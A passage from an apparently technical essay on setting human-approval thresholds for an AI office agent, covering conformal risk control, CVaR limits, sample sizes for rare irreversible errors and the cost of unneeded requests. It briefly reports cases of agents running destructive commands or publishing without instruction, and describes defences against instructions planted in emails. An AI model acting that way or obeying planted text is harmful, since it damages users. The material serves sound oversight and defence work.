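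For each candidate setting, Yu and Liu calculate an upper confidence limit on that average and a lower confidence limit on the share of cases where the system acts. They keep a setting only if the upper limit is at most zero and the lower limit meets a required minimum. The minimum matters because the evidence about executed actions comes only from those actions. Their safety margin grows in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the minimum share, rather than 1 divided by the share itself as in a simpler method, so lowering the minimum from 25% to 1% makes the margin 5 times as wide instead of 25 times. On one image dataset, their method could certify a system that answered 22 percentage points more cases than the simpler method allowed, but on another the simpler method did better.

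Bai and Jin use a different method for cases that arrive in batches. From the calibration data, they calculate a number E ≥ 0 for each new case so that the average of E × L is at most 1. A large E is evidence that the loss L is small. In a batch of m proposals, the system finds the largest k for which at least k proposals have E ≥ m/(αk), and it acts on those. Each executed action then contributes at most αLE/m to the average loss per executed action. Summing these bounds over the batch shows that the expected average loss per executed action is at most α.

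The office company could use this for a nightly batch of invoices. It wouldn't help with actions the agent decides one at a time, because in a batch of one the measure is the loss if the agent acts and zero if it doesn't, which CRC already limits. In small batches, too, the nights when the agent pays nothing count as zero harm and pull the average down.

The share to limit depends on who needs the guarantee. The company's total damage over a month depends on harm per proposal, whereas a supplier who receives a payment no person checked would care about harm per executed action.

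### How many cases a rare harm needs

At τ = 0.6, the agent made one irreversible error in 999 cases, a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be much higher. The upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.47%, because at that rate the agent would have a 5% chance of making at most one error in 999 cases. This assumes the company fixed τ = 0.6 in advance. Since it picked that threshold from five, it should divide the 5% by five, which raises the limit to about 0.66%, above the 0.5% that the budget implies.

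With no errors at all in n cases, the company can rule out a rate of p or more once (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5%, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| To show a rate below | Cases needed with no error | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

At 100 actions a day, collecting 29,956 cases takes about 300 days, and a single error adds almost six months. One failure increases the required number of trials by a similar proportion in other settings. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of trained control policies, needs 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and 77 runs if one fails.

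A small test can also pass a system that is not safe enough. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills on 100 episodes each and failed any skill that had a single safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes this test 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% passes 13% of the time. In a retest of four skills on 300 new layouts each, all succeeded in 96–97% of episodes, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%. The success rate did not show this difference because it averages over all kinds of failure.

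Testing how well a gate stops severe errors takes even more data, because only the severe cases count. The office agent held back 9 of the 10 proposals that would have been irreversible errors. From this, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the gate lets through less than about 39% of such proposals. To show with the same confidence that it lets through less than 5%, the company would need 59 such proposals, and the gate would have to stop all of them. At the observed rate, finding 59 would take about 5,900 labelled actions.

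Li and Yu had this problem with their medical images. Their skin-image test set had 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, one of the cancers they counted as severe, and the system made no harmful choices on them. But after correcting for testing many settings and claims at once, their upper limit on the error rate was still 21.6%. Their method therefore could not certify a 5% limit for this cancer, although it certified one for all the severe skin cases together. A 1% limit would have required at least 1,233 severe chest X-rays (they had 366), 1,015 severe skin images (they had 344) and 918 severe eye images (they had 65), all without an error.

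A company can speed this up by collecting severe cases separately, but these must resemble the severe cases that come up in real work. If invented leaks and frauds are easier to spot than real ones, the gate will look better than it is.

### Harms missing from the calibration set

Suppose that one proposed action in 2,000 is a payment to a fraudster. A calibration set of 999 cases has a 61% chance of containing no such payments. The losses in the table are then the same as if fraud didn't exist, and fraud affects the threshold only through the term B/(n + 1). In the office example, this term is 0.001, a fifth of the budget.

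On average over calibration sets, that allowance is enough. Some sets contain a fraudulent payment, which leads to a stricter threshold if the agent would have made the payment alone. But the allowance doesn't depend on how likely the missing harm is or how exposed the agent is to it. As Bai and Ramdas point out, it is the same at every threshold, even though a cautious agent can usually cause less harm on a new case. It also shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 9,999 cases it would be 0.0001, or 2% of the budget.

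The term guarantees nothing for harms that can't appear in the calibration set, because a new case with such a harm isn't exchangeable with the calibration cases. Test sets often have such gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. The failures include agents running destructive commands or publishing material without being told to. The registry compares these with InjecAgent, a public test set of 1,054 cases that each hide an attacker's instruction in data the agent reads. A company that calibrated only on InjecAgent would therefore have no examples of an agent deleting files by its own mistake.

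The calibration also fails to limit harms that cost more than B. A mistaken payment that could bankrupt the company might cost 10,000 on a scale where the company had set B at 100, and calibration would count it as 100. If 0.5% of actions were such payments, they would cost an average of 50 per action, while the company believed that the limit was 0.5. Raising B to 10,000 while keeping the limit at 0.5 would take at least 19,999 calibration cases. It would be more practical to cap the size of payments the agent can make without asking, so that no payment error can cost more than 100.

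## Limiting severe harms directly

The improved office agent made fewer small errors, so its threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8. It then made four irreversible errors, compared with one for the old version. The company can prevent this trade-off by setting a separate limit on irreversible errors.

### A separate limit for irreversible errors

The loss for this limit is 1 if the agent acts alone and makes an irreversible error, and 0 otherwise. It never falls as τ rises, so conformal risk control works unchanged. With 999 calibration cases, a threshold passes if

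$$\frac{\text{irreversible errors} + 1}{1{,}000} \le \text{limit}.$$

With a limit of 0.2%, the agent may make at most one irreversible error in the calibration data. A threshold of 0.6 passes and 0.8 fails for both the old agent and the improved one. A limit of 0.1% allows no irreversible errors, which gives τ = 0.4, and 999 cases are too few to support a lower limit.

The company can add limits for the other classes, such as 5% for minor errors and 1.5% for moderate ones. Each limit gives its own threshold, and the company uses the lowest. All three guarantees hold without any correction, because lowering the threshold never increases any loss. In the office data, all three limits give a threshold of 0.6. The company no longer has to claim that an irreversible error is a hundred times worse than a minor one, but it still has to decide what rate of each kind of error it will accept.

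A separate limit also makes learn-then-test (LTT) more efficient, because an exact binomial test applies when every loss is 0 or 1. With a limit of 0.5% on irreversible errors and δ = 0.1, the p-value at τ = 0.6 is 0.04, so LTT certifies that threshold, whereas it stopped at 0.4 under the weighted budget of 0.005. The agent can act more often partly because milder errors no longer have a limit, so the company would want to test a second limit for those.

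### Errors among severe cases

These limits count errors per proposed action. If fraudsters send the company twice as many fake invoices, the agent will pay about twice as many of them at the same threshold. The share of fake invoices that it pays stays the same, provided the risk model scores the new ones like the old ones. A limit on that share therefore still holds when the danger becomes more or less common.

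Statisticians study such limits as Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps a classifier's error rate on one class below a chosen level while minimizing errors on the other. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) extended this to several classes ranked by severity, limiting the share of patients in each class whom the classifier places in a milder one.

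*HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for that method, includes an example with a 20% limit for the most severe class and a 5% limit for the next. The user accepted a 5% chance of exceeding the first limit and a 20% chance of exceeding the second. An ordinary classifier exceeded the limits in 82% and 98% of runs, respectively, while the hierarchical one exceeded them in 4.8% and 14.2%. Overall error rose from 22.3% to 22.7%, presumably because the hierarchical classifier mostly replaced dangerous mistakes with safe ones.

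*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) lets the classifier decline some cases, since strictly limiting one kind of error can leave the other kind too common. It also points out that limiting errors among the cases *assigned* to a class doesn't limit errors among the cases that *belong* to it. For example, fraud could make up a tiny share of the office agent's payments even if the agent paid every fake invoice it received.

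The medical system of Li and Yu, which they call HC-ROCP, limits errors among severe cases. Clinicians first listed the severe conditions and the harmful actions for each task. For chest X-rays, all three abnormal diagnoses counted as severe, and taking no action counted as harmful. For each image, the system goes through every possible set S of diagnoses and finds the action with the lowest worst-case loss for that set. It then chooses the set with the lowest value of

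$$\rho(S) - \beta\, P(S) + \gamma\, P(\text{severe}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the action for } S \text{ is harmful}\}.$$

Here ρ(S) is the worst-case loss, P(S) is the model's probability that the true diagnosis is in the set, and β and γ are settings. With γ = 0, this is an earlier method with no special protection for severe cases. The γ term is the penalty that cut harmful actions on severe X-rays to 0.54%.

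Li and Yu then tested how much their data could prove. They split the calibration data into three parts. They used the first to propose candidate settings, the second to check that the sets contained the true diagnosis often enough, and the third to count harmful actions among severe cases. With M candidates and G groups of severe cases, they ran M(1 + G) exact binomial tests. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 5%, they ran each test at

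$$\eta = \frac{0.05}{M(1+G)}.$$

For X-rays this meant 2,394 candidates and four groups, or 11,970 tests. The chosen settings led to two harmful actions in 366 severe cases, a rate of 0.55%. After the correction, the upper limit on that rate was 4.69%, so Li and Yu certified a 5% limit but not a 1% one.

With no errors in n cases, the upper limit is $1 - \eta^{1/n}$. This formula gives the 21.6% limit for squamous-cell carcinoma, the skin cancer with only 42 cases. Most of that width comes from the correction, but a single uncorrected test at 95% confidence would still have given 6.9%, too high to certify 5%. Hoeffding's bound, which is cruder, would have given 34.8% at the corrected level.

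Fewer candidates make the tests easier to pass. With one candidate instead of 2,394, a 1% limit would require 459 error-free severe X-rays instead of 1,233, which is still more than the 366 available. An agent with one threshold and a handful of candidate values would need a number of severe examples close to the low end of that range.

The penalty looks less valuable than the tests. On X-rays, plain CRC over an ordered list of actions did about as well as HC-ROCP, with an error rate of 0.30% and a loss of 1.360, compared with 0.54% and 1.181. On skin images, always choosing the safe action gave no errors and a loss of 1.249, while HC-ROCP had an error rate of 0.66% and a loss of 1.530. Letting the system ask a person made more difference. When Li and Yu allowed referrals at a modelled cost of 0.6 and assumed that referrals do no harm, the system referred 25% of X-rays, its error rate fell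 from 0.50% to 0.18%, and its loss fell from 1.080 to 0.288.

### A limit for each part of an action

An error in the account number of a payment does far more damage than an error in the memo line. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* assigns each field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content, and sets a separate threshold for each role. The method protects against text planted by an attacker, such as a hidden instruction in an email. A field counts as violated if such text changes the field's value against the user's intent.

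A field's risk score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system accepts a field if its score is at most the threshold for its role. Otherwise it restores a trusted value, if it has one, or stops and escalates. CRC runs separately on each role's calibration fields, so the lowest limit that a role with n calibration fields can support is 1/(n + 1).

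Limiting the average violation rate over all fields to α still allows a rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of the fields. Targets made up about 12% of fields in the test data, so a 1% limit on the average would allow violations in up to about 8% of targets.

The tests replayed recorded runs of six language models. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks that contain attacks, a 10% limit on the average let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while a separate 1% limit let through none. On InjecAgent, the method with one overall limit kept violations at 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

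Weighting fields in the loss by risk or rarity, while still using one threshold, didn't solve the problem. These losses either exceeded the 1% limit on some models or cut task success to 0.4% on one, probably because the same score means different things in different fields. For example, the body of an email may properly resemble the message it answers, but its recipient shouldn't come from a stranger's text.

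Separate limits greatly reduce autonomy. Agents completed 35.1% of tasks without any defence, 9.9% when the system stopped at every rejected field, and 25.2% when it restored trusted values. With a simpler defence that used one fixed threshold for individual fields and restored trusted values, agents completed 32.3% of tasks, but attacks succeeded in 2.1% of runs, compared with none under separate limits. These estimates come from recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish after a block.

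Most of the protection came from having a separate threshold for each role, and less came from the conformal correction. Per-role thresholds carried over unchanged to new models and attacks stayed within a 2% limit every time, with or without the correction. After recalibration on the new data, they met the limit 97.5% of the time with the correction and 89.4% without it.

Credentials were too rare for a limit of their own. Each calibration set had between 0 and 22 of them, and the lowest possible limit averaged 6.7% for the model with the most credentials and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. The researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands, which allowed a 1% limit for the pool. That limit applies to the pool's average, so credentials could exceed it for the same reason that targets exceeded the overall average.

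The rate also depends on how common attacks are. In the test data, attackers had tampered with about 91% of the target fields. In an office where they tamper with one in 200, a 1% limit over all target fields would hold even if every attack succeeded. As with fake invoices, the remedy is to calibrate on the attacked fields alone. A 1% limit then requires at least 99 attacked fields.

For the office agent, a separate limit on wrong account numbers would use only the calibration cases that are payments. If 60 of the 999 cases were payments, the lowest possible limit would be 1/61, or 1.6%, and a limit of 0.5% would need 199 payments. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) likewise groups cases by the action taken, so that a guarantee holds for each kind of action and good results on one kind can't offset bad results on another.

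### The worst one percent of cases

Instead of drawing a line between severe errors and the rest, the company can limit the tail of the loss. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, is the average loss over a fixed share of the worst cases. The three agents with the same average loss in the previous section have very different tails:

| Errors the agent makes alone | Worst 100 of 10,000 actions | Average loss | CVaR, worst 1% |
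|---|---|---|---|
| Only minor (5,000) | 100 minor errors | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Only moderate (500) | 100 moderate errors | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Only irreversible (50) | 50 irreversible errors, 50 harmless actions | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Limiting this CVaR to a given value restricts irreversible errors a hundred times more tightly than limiting the average loss to the same value. If a share p of the agent's actions are irreversible errors, and p is at most 1%, those errors all fall in the worst 1% of actions, so the CVaR is at least p/0.01. A CVaR limit of 0.1 therefore allows irreversible errors on at most 0.1% of actions.

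Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open whether conformal risk control could limit CVaR. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, showed that it can. They start from a formula that turns CVaR into an ordinary average:

$$\text{CVaR}_{1\%}(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{E[\max(L - t,\, 0)]}{0.01} \right\}.$$

The minimum is at the loss that separates the worst 1% of cases from the rest. For the agent that makes only minor errors, t = 0.01 gives 0.01. For the agent that makes only irreversible errors, t = 0 gives 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. Any other t gives a value that is too high.

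The company can therefore fix t in advance, replace each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/0.01, replace the largest loss B in the same way, and apply the CRC rule. The new loss still never falls as τ rises, and a limit on its average is also a limit on CVaR. The guarantee requires that t doesn't depend on the calibration cases. Yeh and colleagues recommend using separate data to choose the t that allows the loosest threshold. The office company could use its first 1,000 actions for this.

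The table shows the result for the 999 calibration cases. A threshold passes if its value in the column for the chosen t is within the CVaR limit.

| τ | Average loss in the worst 10 cases | t = 0 | t = 0.01 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.037 | 0.15 | 0.136 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.298 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.685 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.369 | 1.09 |

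For the office agent, a CVaR limit of 0.3 gives a threshold of 0.4 at t = 0 and 0.6 at the other two values of t. At t = 0, every value is 100 times the one in the ordinary CRC table, so the company would be limiting the weighted average again in different units. At t = 0.1, minor and moderate errors drop out of the sum, so the rule limits only irreversible errors, as the separate limit does.

With 999 calibration cases, the lowest possible CVaR limit is 0.1, reached at t = 0. The allowance for the new case is then 1/0.01 = 100, and 100/1,000 is 0.1 even if no calibration case has any loss. This is 100 times the lowest possible limit on the average loss, which was 0.001. But a CVaR limit of 0.1 caps irreversible errors at 0.1%, which is also the lowest cap that a separate limit on them could reach with 999 cases. The company would need 9,999 cases to lower the CVaR limit to 0.01, at which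 the worst 1% of actions would be no worse than minor errors on average.

A CVaR limit doesn't replace the limit on the average. An agent that made a moderate error on every action would have a CVaR of 0.1 and pass a limit of 0.1. A company that chooses CVaR should also keep the weighted budget and use the stricter of the two thresholds.

In a test on battery trading, Yeh and colleagues limited the losses from wrong electricity price forecasts. The trading objective combined profit with battery wear and flexibility. With the same limit of 2, the objective scored 8.6 when the limit covered losses on the worst 10% of days and 1.8 when the limit covered the worst 1%. The realised tail losses were 1.6 and 1.3, so the stricter version left more of its limit unused. Training the forecasting model to account for the risk limit recovered 7% to 23% of the objective on average, depending on the setting.

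### Tail limits with stated confidence or over time

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit a wider family of risks, distortion risks, at a given confidence level. A distortion risk is a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss. Equal weight on all quantiles gives the mean, and equal weight on the top 1% gives the CVaR above. For each threshold, they sort the losses, take the weighted average, and add a margin based on the normal distribution to get an upper limit on the risk. They choose the loosest threshold for which the upper limit is within the target at that threshold and every stricter one.

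They tested the method on toxic replies from the language model Llama 2 7B. A second model scored each reply for toxicity, and the system kept sampling replies until one scored below the threshold. The realised tail risk stayed within every target, and the method needed fewer samples per answer than two more cautious versions. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from a copy that the researchers had deliberately biased. The system needed fewer samples when the ratings and scores agreed more closely.

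The margin is only accurate with enough data in the tail. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 6,000 prompts and protected at most the worst 10%, which left 600 tail cases. The office agent has ten. At τ = 0.4, their formula gives a 90% upper limit of about 0.057 on the worst-1% CVaR, well below the 0.1 that the exact method can support. Suppose the agent really makes irreversible errors on 0.1% of actions, so that its true CVaR is at least 0.1. A set of 999 cases then has a 37% chance of containing none of those errors, and the formula would report something near 0.057. Its 90% confidence would fail more than a third of the time. (The proof also assumes that losses vary continuously, which three severity levels don't.)

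The two cautious versions hold for any sample size. The simpler one, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, allows every quantile level to be off by 3.9 percentage points when there are 999 cases and δ = 0.1. That margin is larger than the worst 1% itself, so the upper limit is the largest possible loss. The limit becomes useful for the worst 1% only after about 15,000 cases.

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption by updating the threshold after every case. One update keeps an estimate of t, and the other moves the threshold:

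$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau - \gamma\left(t + \frac{\max(L - t,\, 0)}{0.01} - \alpha\right),$$

where α is the CVaR limit and γ is a step size. They proved that the CVaR of the losses that actually occur exceeds α by at most a constant divided by √T after T cases, even if an adversary picks the cases. In tests on toxic text with shifting prompts, where they protected the worst 15%, the realised CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1. A fixed threshold from the first 1,000 cases was far too strict.

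The constant is very large for the office agent. For the worst 15% of cases, the proven bound on the excess falls to 0.1 after about 25,000 cases. For the worst 1%, this takes more than 600 million cases.

The update rule also adjusts for irreversible errors only after the agent makes them. With γ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and t near zero, each harmless action raises the threshold by 0.005, so the agent moves from asking every time to full autonomy within 200 harmless actions. One irreversible error then lowers the threshold by about 5, and the agent asks about everything for the next 800 or so actions. This meets the guarantee on average, with one irreversible error per thousand actions. The rule is reasonable for managing toxic replies or daily trading losses, which are frequent and survivable, but it would not suit a company whose main worry is a leaked salary file.

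### Data, weights and a promise that outsiders can check

The limits require different amounts of data and different decisions from the company. The table gives the smallest calibration set that CRC can use if the set contains no errors of the relevant kind.

| Limit | Error-free cases needed | What the company has to define | What it can tell an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible errors, 0.1% of proposals | 999 actions | Which errors are irreversible | At most one proposed action in 1,000 is an irreversible error |
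| Irreversible errors, 5% of dangerous proposals | 19 dangerous proposals, or about 1,900 actions | Which errors are irreversible | The agent carries out at most one in 20 of the irreversible errors it proposes |
| Wrong account numbers, 0.5% of payments | 199 payments | Roles of fields and what counts as a violation | At most one payment in 200 has the wrong account |
| CVaR of 0.1, worst 1% | 999 actions | A weight for every severity level, the share of 1%, and t | The worst 1% of actions average at most a tenth of the worst harm |

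The first three statements are rates that an insurer or a customer can check against a log, provided both sides agree on which errors count. The CVaR statement depends on the weights, so anyone who rejects the weights has to reject the number too. CVaR works better when harm varies smoothly, as with sums of money, because a class limit would ignore a loss just below the threshold and count one just above it as severe.

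The office agent's harms fall into three classes, so there is little reason to prefer CVaR to a separate limit on irreversible errors alongside the weighted budget. Separate limits on account numbers are worth adding once the company has a few hundred payments.

### When a person should always approve

Some errors are so harmful that no realistic calibration set can show they are rare enough. If the company could accept one irreversible payment error in 100,000 actions, CRC would need 99,999 calibration cases without one. A rule that a person must approve every payment to a new recipient needs no calibration cases. It is also harder to get around, since the recipient is still new even if an attacker learns to produce low risk scores.

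IMDA, Singapore's media and information technology regulator, advises organisations to require human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit that oversight regularly. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, accountable public servants should authorise consequential actions.

A rule works best if it covers few actions and a program can recognise them from the request itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire and start to approve by reflex, so a policy that sends them more actions can be less safe. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which the system blocks some actions outright, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person.

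A short list of this kind can make it much easier to calibrate the remaining actions. Suppose the company had written its list before it collected the 999 cases, and the list included all ten proposals that would have been irreversible errors. The largest remaining weight would be 0.1. At τ = 1.0, the losses from minor and moderate errors add up to 4, and (4 + 0.1)/1,000 is 0.0041, which is within the budget of 0.005. The agent could then act alone on everything that isn't on the list. If the list covered 80 of the 999 actions, the agent would ask 80 times instead of 149.

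This depends on the list being complete, which the data can't prove. If the list missed one of the ten, B would have to stay at 1, and τ = 1.0 would fail at 0.006, though τ = 0.8 would still pass. The company should keep B at 1 and accept the lower threshold unless the agent's permissions rule out any unlisted irreversible error.

A cap on the size of each action does not limit the total, because an agent can make many small payments that each fall under the cap. In tests reported in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), gates that judged actions one at a time approved every action, and total exposure reached up to 48 times the risk limit. When the system added each action's exposure to a running total before the action, every run that counted exposure correctly stayed within the limit.

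Approval also depends on the judgment of the person who gives it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models expected harm as the product of a harmful action's likelihood, severity and spread. In that model, when harm is irreversible, neither review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for prevention, which means making the agent unable to take the action at all. For an error that the company couldn't survive, such as emptying its main account, it is safer to give the agent no access to that account and let it pay from a smaller one.

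## Setting the cost of an unneeded request for help

The limits so far apply only to harm and assign no cost to asking for help. At τ = 0.6, the office agent asks for help with 149 of its 999 actions, and 60 of those actions would have been harmless. The company hasn't yet set a cost for an unneeded request, so it can't say whether 60 is too many.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that an action does harm, c the cost of that harm and q the cost of a request for help, all measured in minor errors. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is p × c. If it asks and the person always stops the harm, the cost is q. The agent should therefore ask when

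$$p \times c > q.$$

With q = 1, the agent should ask about a possible irreversible error (c = 100) when its probability is above 1%, and about a possible moderate error (c = 10) when its probability is above 10%. It should never ask about a possible minor error (c = 1), because asking adds as much loss as the error would.

People sometimes approve harmful actions, so let γ be the share of errors that get through even though the agent asked. Asking then costs q + γpc, and the agent should ask when

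$$(1-\gamma) \times p \times c > q.$$

If the person catches only half of the errors, the two cutoffs double to 2% and 20%.

When an action can go wrong in several ways, the expected loss is the sum of p × c over all of them. A threshold can therefore apply the rule only if the risk score estimates expected loss, as in the earlier example of the meeting invitation and the payment, rather than just the chance of any harm.

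The company could also penalize only unneeded requests, reasoning that people don't mind a question that prevents serious harm. The condition becomes pc > (1−p)q, which moves the cutoffs only slightly, to 0.99% and 9.1%.

Reading a question takes little time. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve or deny all 18 actions of a simulated assistant spent 142 seconds on them, about eight seconds each. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much the approval prompt showed. If a minor error counts as one unit and takes five minutes to fix, eight to 39 seconds are 0.03 to 0.13 units. These figures exclude the time people need to get back to their own work and the delay while the agent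 waits for an answer.

### The price hidden in a harm budget

A company that sets a harm budget implicitly decides how much harm a request for help must prevent to be worth making, even if it never considered such requests. The table shows how much harm the office agent avoids in the calibration data each time the company tightens the threshold by one step.

| Change in τ | Extra requests | Harm avoided (cost units) | Harm avoided per extra request |
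|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 49 | 730 | 14.9 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 100 | 430 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 150 | 190 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 200 | 45 | 0.23 |

By choosing 0.6, the company accepted 100 more questions that each avoided 4.3 units of harm, and turned down another 150 that would each have avoided 1.27 units. Its choice makes sense only if a question is as bad as 1.27 to 4.3 units of harm, or about six to 21 minutes at five minutes per unit.

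That is a lot for a question people can answer in under a minute. If reading time were the only cost, the best of the five thresholds would be 0.2, because even the last step avoids more harm than the questions cost. If interruptions and delays bring the cost to one unit, the best threshold is 0.4. The company should ask its employees what a question costs them. If they say two minutes, the harm budget is too loose or the harm costs are too high.

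These estimates are very noisy because a few irreversible errors dominate them. One such error accounts for 100 of the 190 units avoided by moving from 0.6 to 0.4. Without it, the estimate for this step would be 0.6 units per extra request, and with two it would be 1.93. Allowing only for chance in the number of irreversible errors, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 4.3 for this step and about 1.9 to 10 for the step from 0.8 to 0.6. In the company's first 1,000 actions, moving from 0.6 to 0.4 avoided 2.47 units per extra request, nearly twice as much as in the calibration data. The estimates are precise enough to detect a cost that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that is wrong by a factor of two.

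### Measuring how often the agent asks too much

An agent's help rate is the share of cases in which it asks for help, whether or not it needs to. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured an over-ask rate, the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asked for help, and an overstep rate, the share of tasks it got wrong among those it did alone.

In their kitchen tests, a planner that simply listed the options it considered valid had a help rate of 63.0%. The calibrated version of Introspective Planning had exactly the same help rate, but its overstep rate was 21.6%, against 36.2% for the simple planner. An uncalibrated version of Introspective Planning asked more often, in 67.5% of tasks. It never asked about an unambiguous one, and its overstep rate was 3.8%. Anyone who ranked these planners by help rate would have put the best one last. (It has no guarantee, which is the argument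 for calibrating at all.)

A robot can also offer bad options when it is right to ask for help. If someone wants a soda, for example, it shouldn't offer an apple alongside a Coke and a Sprite. KnowNo's option sets included something that went against the instruction in 51.0% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for calibrated Introspective Planning.

For the office agent, the equivalent of an unambiguous task is a harmless action, of which the calibration set has 859:

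| τ | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 42% | 1.0% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 21% | 3.3% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 7% | 6.0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.3% | 9.9% | 94% |

The last column matters to the people who answer, because an employee who keeps seeing requests about harmless actions has less reason to read the next one carefully. Most of the actions they see are harmful at τ = 0.6, but nearly three quarters are harmless at τ = 0.2.

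### Minimising requests, limiting them or adding them to the loss

The simplest way to account for questions is to fix the harm budget and choose the threshold with the fewest requests. With one threshold, that is the highest one that passes. This doesn't require setting a cost per question and leaves the guarantee intact, but it uses up the harm budget even where a few questions would prevent a lot of damage. A company that has set a cost per question can lower the threshold afterwards. If conformal risk control (CRC) gives τ = 0.6, the company may still use 0.4, because the harm at a lower threshold is never larger. At q = 1, harm and questions together total 349 units at 0.4 and 389 at 0.6.

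The company can instead set a limit on requests in addition to the limit on harm. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* does this for robots that must guess what a person intends. Its method, RCIP, applies learn-then-test (LTT) to both limits. In one simulated task, a robot car and a human driver have to pass through narrow hallways. The driver has picked one of five hallways, and the robot can ask which one.

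With 400 calibration cases and a 15% limit on missing the right action, RCIP's plans succeeded 86% of the time, and the robot asked for help in 27% of them. KnowNo's plans succeeded 87% of the time, and the robot asked for help in 58% of them. Without any help, 59% of plans succeeded.

The saving probably came from other parts of RCIP, not the limit on requests. RCIP also adjusts how sharply the model's confidence separates the options, and the robot asks only if the possible intentions call for different actions. A better prediction model helped even more, cutting requests to 4% at a success rate of 87%. When a real robot arm sorted household objects with a weaker model, RCIP asked in 87% of plans and KnowNo in 98%. The results for a household navigation task look like a mistake, because they show RCIP succeeding 86% of the time with no requests, although a robot that always took its most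 confident action without asking succeeded only 61% of the time.

In the hallway task, as the researchers lowered the limits on errors and on requests for help, the number of settings that met both fell to zero.

The office company would run into this problem if it wanted the agent to ask about at most 35% of actions. If it tested the thresholds from the strictest upwards, it would fail at the first step, since the agent asks about half of its actions at τ = 0.2. It can instead run two sequences of tests, each with δ = 0.05. The harm tests start at 0.2 and move up, and the request tests start at 1.0 and move down. Thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 pass the harm tests, and every threshold from 1.0 down to 0.4 passes the request tests, so τ = 0.4 meets both limits. No threshold would meet both if the limit on requests were 25%.

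Adding the cost of questions to the loss looks neater than keeping two limits. The loss is w if the agent acts and does harm, and q/B if it asks, which is 0.01 at q = 1. As with any penalty for asking, the loss on a harmless action falls once τ passes its score. The average, in cost units per action, therefore falls at first and rises only when the extra harm outweighs the saved questions:

| | Always ask | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.0 |
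|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm plus questions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.40 |

That rules out CRC for a budget as small as the office agent's. LTT can handle such a loss, but with a limit on the sum, always asking no longer has a loss of zero. If the limit were 0.5 per action, always asking would exceed it, and the company would have no safe setting to fall back on when every threshold failed. Limiting the sum also lets the agent do more harm if it asks fewer questions.

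It is better for the guarantee to limit only harm, and for the company to count questions when it chooses among the thresholds that pass, picking the one with the lowest total cost. LTT certifies the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4. The company would choose 0.4 at q = 1 and 0.2 at q = 0.13.

### Cheaper checks than a person

An agent often has options besides acting or asking. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the cost rule to several kinds of check. The system adds the cost of running each check to the expected harm that gets past it, then picks the option with the lowest total. In their simulation, automatic verification misses 42% of errors, a trial run in a sandbox (an isolated copy where nothing is permanent) misses 15%, and human approval misses 4%.

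Suppose the office company could check an action with a second model, which costs 0.1 units and misses 42% of errors, or with an employee, who costs 1 unit and misses 4%. The agent should then act alone when the expected harm is below about 0.17 units, use the second model up to about 2.4, and ask the employee above that. Without the second model, it would have to ask the employee about every action with an expected harm above 1.04.

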